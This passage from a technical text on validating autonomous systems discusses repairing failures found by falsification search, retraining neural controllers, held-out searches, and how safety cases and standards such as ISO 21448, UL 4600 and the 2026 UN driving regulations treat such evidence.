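In the table, the repaired system is slightly safer than one that passed the first time, because the team knows that the easy fault is gone. This result assumes that the two faults are unrelated, but a fault is usually also evidence about how carefully engineers built the rest of the system. Suppose half of all projects are careful and have a 10% chance of each fault, while the other half are careless and have a 90% chance of each. The overall chance of each fault is still 50%. After a clean first search, the expected failure rate is now 3.2 per million runs. After a search that finds the easy fault, a repair and a clean rerun of the same search, it is 8.0 per million, or 2.5 times as high, because the project was probably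 careless.

A repair can also make another failure easier to find. In the toy problem, the search that started at x = 0 stopped in the narrow strip at 3. Once developers repair the strip, robustness falls only toward the region below −3.2, and the same search leads straight to that region. A rerun that finds no failure is therefore more informative if the first search stopped at its first counterexample than if it had already explored widely.

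### Retraining on counterexamples

Engineers can often repair conventional software by changing a rule, but a neural network usually needs more training. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes such a repair for TaxiNet, a network that uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway centerline. In a falsification scenario that varied the aircraft's position, the lighting and other conditions, the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of simulated runs. The researchers then trained a new version of the network on new data generated from the same scenario. The new version left the runway in 3.9% of about 4,000 runs. The share of runs that met a requirement to settle near the centerline rose from 55% to 82%.

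Retraining removed the unwanted effects of clouds and time of day, but other failures remained. The researchers then used cross-entropy sampling to generate training data containing more of those failures. With 4,000 runs, the 3.9% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the improvement. But the test conditions came from the same scenario as the training data, so the result may not hold in conditions outside it.

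*Learning Distributed Controllers for V-Formation* (2020) trains a neural controller to bring a simulated flock into a V and uses new random tests after each repair. The researchers run the controller from 10,000 random starting states for 50 time steps each. A controller can start well and go wrong later, so they also take training data from later states in each failed run. They leave out states near the end, where too little time remains to tell whether the controller would have recovered. After retraining, they test the controller on 10,000 new starting states.

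The success rate on that batch determines whether retraining continues, so the batch is not quite an independent check. A team that stops when the rate is high enough will sometimes stop on a batch where it was high by chance. Measuring the rate on a new batch, drawn after the decision to stop, would avoid this.

The size of the fresh test also limits what it can show. *AutoRepair* (2023) repairs neural controllers for small simulated systems using 10,000 random runs, and keeps another 1,000 for testing. The six original controllers failed in 1.9% to 18% of the retraining runs. A test of 1,000 runs can easily show a large improvement on such rates. But even if none of the 1,000 runs failed, the upper bound on the failure probability would be 0.3%, far above the rates that matter for aircraft.

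### Regression tests and new failures

A regression test replays a known failure after every change to the system. Failures found by search are easy to replay because the tester has stored the disturbances that caused them. But a counterexample often depends on the exact timing of the old controller. If a new version of a collision avoidance system issues its advisory one second earlier, the same random pilot actions may lead to a harmless encounter, although slightly different actions would still cause a near mid-air collision. So the tester should also run a new search from the same starting conditions.

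A repair can be too narrow in the same way. The incomplete fix for duplicate waypoints mentioned earlier would have passed a replay of many known failures.

Repairs can also break things that used to work. *Arachne* (2019) compares two repairs for image classifiers, retraining and directly adjusting selected weights. Retraining raised one classifier's accuracy on its training data from 85.26% to 85.51%. But retraining also changed many classifications it was not meant to affect. It both corrected and broke more images than the direct method, including images that neither method had used. A net gain of 25 images in 10,000 could mean 25 corrected and none broken, or 525 corrected and 500 broken.

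In a vehicle, each case that a repair breaks could be a new failure. An improved average would not reveal it, and a rerun aimed at the old failures could miss it. Differential AST, with the previous version as the baseline, is better for finding these failures because it rewards runs in which the new version fails and the old one does not.

### Held-out searches

Machine learning researchers keep some data out of training so that they can measure performance on examples the model has not seen. A team can hold out a search method in the same way, with developers using one search to find and repair failures and a separate group running a different one at the end. In the example with two faults, suppose the held-out search has a 60% chance of finding the hard fault. If it finds nothing, the chance that the hard fault is present falls from 49% to 28%. Repeating the original search and finding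 nothing would lower it only to 47%.

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) provides some evidence that a second method finds failures that the first one left. It reports repairs to several small networks, including ones that choose advisories for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. The repair begins with a fast search for counterexamples, and a slower formal verifier then takes over. The verifier often found more counterexamples instead of just confirming the repair, and the networks needed several further repairs. Even so, one of the two fast searches that the study tried often made the whole process much quicker.

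Most of the systems discussed here are too large for a verifier, so the held-out method would have to be another search. *ReMAV* (2023) compares several ways of disturbing a simulated car. Its own method found steering errors that the other methods missed. These errors took the car off the road, mostly near the start and end of a run.

The two searches need to differ in which failures they can miss. Running AST with a neural network after AST with tree search changes the optimizer, but if both use the same simulator, disturbances and miss distance, they can miss many of the same failures. When the first search is itself a learned opponent, the team should at least train a new one against the repaired system. Sharif (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, trained an adversarial car to cause driving errors, then retrained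 the tested car on what the adversary did. The retrained car may have learned to handle only that adversary, and the team can find out only by testing it against a different one.

A held-out search also loses value as developers repair the failures it finds, because the remaining failures are increasingly those that both searches miss. The team then needs a third method or has to treat further clean runs as weak evidence.

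### Search results in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The developer breaks a broad claim, such as "the truck avoids collisions on highways", into narrower ones, such as "the truck avoids collisions when another vehicle cuts in". Each narrow claim needs evidence and an argument for why that evidence supports it.

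A counterexample directly contradicts the claim, so the developer has to repair the fault, narrow the claim or explain why the failure is acceptable. A search that finds no failures supports the claim only if the four premises discussed earlier hold, about the property, the disturbances, the simulator and the detection probability, and the developer should justify each of them in the safety case.

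The report should also include the history of the search, because the final clean run alone does not show whether it was the first run or the twentieth. As the example with careful and careless projects shows, that difference can matter more than the final run's result. An assessor would want to know how many failures each search found, what the developers changed after each one, and whether anyone had used the held-out search before.

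### What the standards ask for

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even though no component has broken, for example because a sensor performs poorly in glare or the designers overlooked a situation. It has separate clauses for known and unknown scenarios. For unknown hazardous scenarios, ISO (2022) asks for validation results and an evaluation of the residual risk. Another clause covers observing the system in operation and resolving problems that appear.

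A directed search turns unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones. Developers can then repair the faults involved and test the repairs, but they still have to evaluate the risk from scenarios that nobody has found. Rerunning the search without finding a failure contributes very little to that evaluation. The 2022 edition of the ISO standard is still the published one, but ISO (2026) lists a revision that has been at an early working-draft stage since July 3, 2026.

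UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, standardizes the safety case, as its lead technical contributor, Philip Koopman, told Mobility Engineering in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. It lists topics that the developer must consider, but UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the lists as non-exhaustive, with design teams expected to add their own topics. Meeting the requirements is "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk, so a developer can't satisfy it simply by running a fixed number of scenarios. The third edition, announced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), was still the latest listed in June 2026.

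The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both require a safety case. According to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

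Neither text binds manufacturers directly in December 2026. In a notice of July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that are party to the agreement six months to object to Regulation No. 185, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of those countries object. The global regulation is already established, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country decides through its own process whether to include it in national rules. Work on amendments to both texts has begun, and GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the deadline for final drafts.

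Scenario testing under the UN rules may include simulation, and the manufacturer must describe the test environment it used. Assessors can also run confirmatory tests. A proposed explanation of that provision, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, allows these tests to be virtual and to go beyond the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. Such tests could serve as a held-out search. But the same explanation refers assessors to the manufacturer's safety claims and scenarios when they choose their tests. An assessor who stayed close to those scenarios would mostly retest what the manufacturer had already tested and repaired.

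Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organization, makes a related criticism in its comments on the draft global regulation. It warns that without independent evaluation a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. It also asks how anyone will measure the draft's benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver".

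### Directed search and operational data

A safety case for a system that rarely fails is arguably incomplete without a directed search. An assessor who saw only the commercial trucking planner's 2,000 random runs would not have known about the collisions that directed searches found. Waiting for failures to appear in service would put other road users at risk, and the rarest failures could take many years to appear.

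The opposing view is that a search cannot support a numerical claim about risk unless data from operation back it up. In *Towards assurance case evidence generation through search based testing*, Cao, Thibeault and colleagues (2021) accept that falsification is practical and effective for finding faults, but point out that it gives no guarantee when it finds nothing, which limits its use as evidence in a safety case. They report progress toward guarantees for searches of limited length on the F-16 ground-avoidance problem. Such a guarantee would still apply only to the simulated system.

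Suppose importance sampling gives a collision probability of one in a million per cut-in. That is one collision per 10 million miles if a truck meets a cut-in every 10 miles, but one per 100 million miles if it meets one every 100 miles. Simulating cut-ins cannot determine which figure is right because it does not measure how often they occur on the road.

The second view is correct about numerical claims, but the data do not have to come from the new system's own crashes. Engineers built the encounter model for ACAS X from radar records of ordinary air traffic before any airline flew with the system, and recordings of highway traffic could show how often vehicles cut in. A team can combine such data with a search that estimates failure probability, predict a failure rate before deployment, and then check the prediction by monitoring the system in service.

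That check needs the distance driven as well as the number of crashes, and Consumer Reports asks regulators to collect both. If the safety case predicts one cut-in collision per 10 million miles, a fleet that drives 20 million miles should have about two. If that prediction were correct, seven or more would occur less than 0.5% of the time, so a fleet that had seven would almost certainly show that the predicted rate was too low. With no collisions at all, the 95% upper bound would be one per 6.7 million miles, still higher than the predicted rate. The fleet would have to drive 30 million miles without a collision to support the prediction at 95% confidence.
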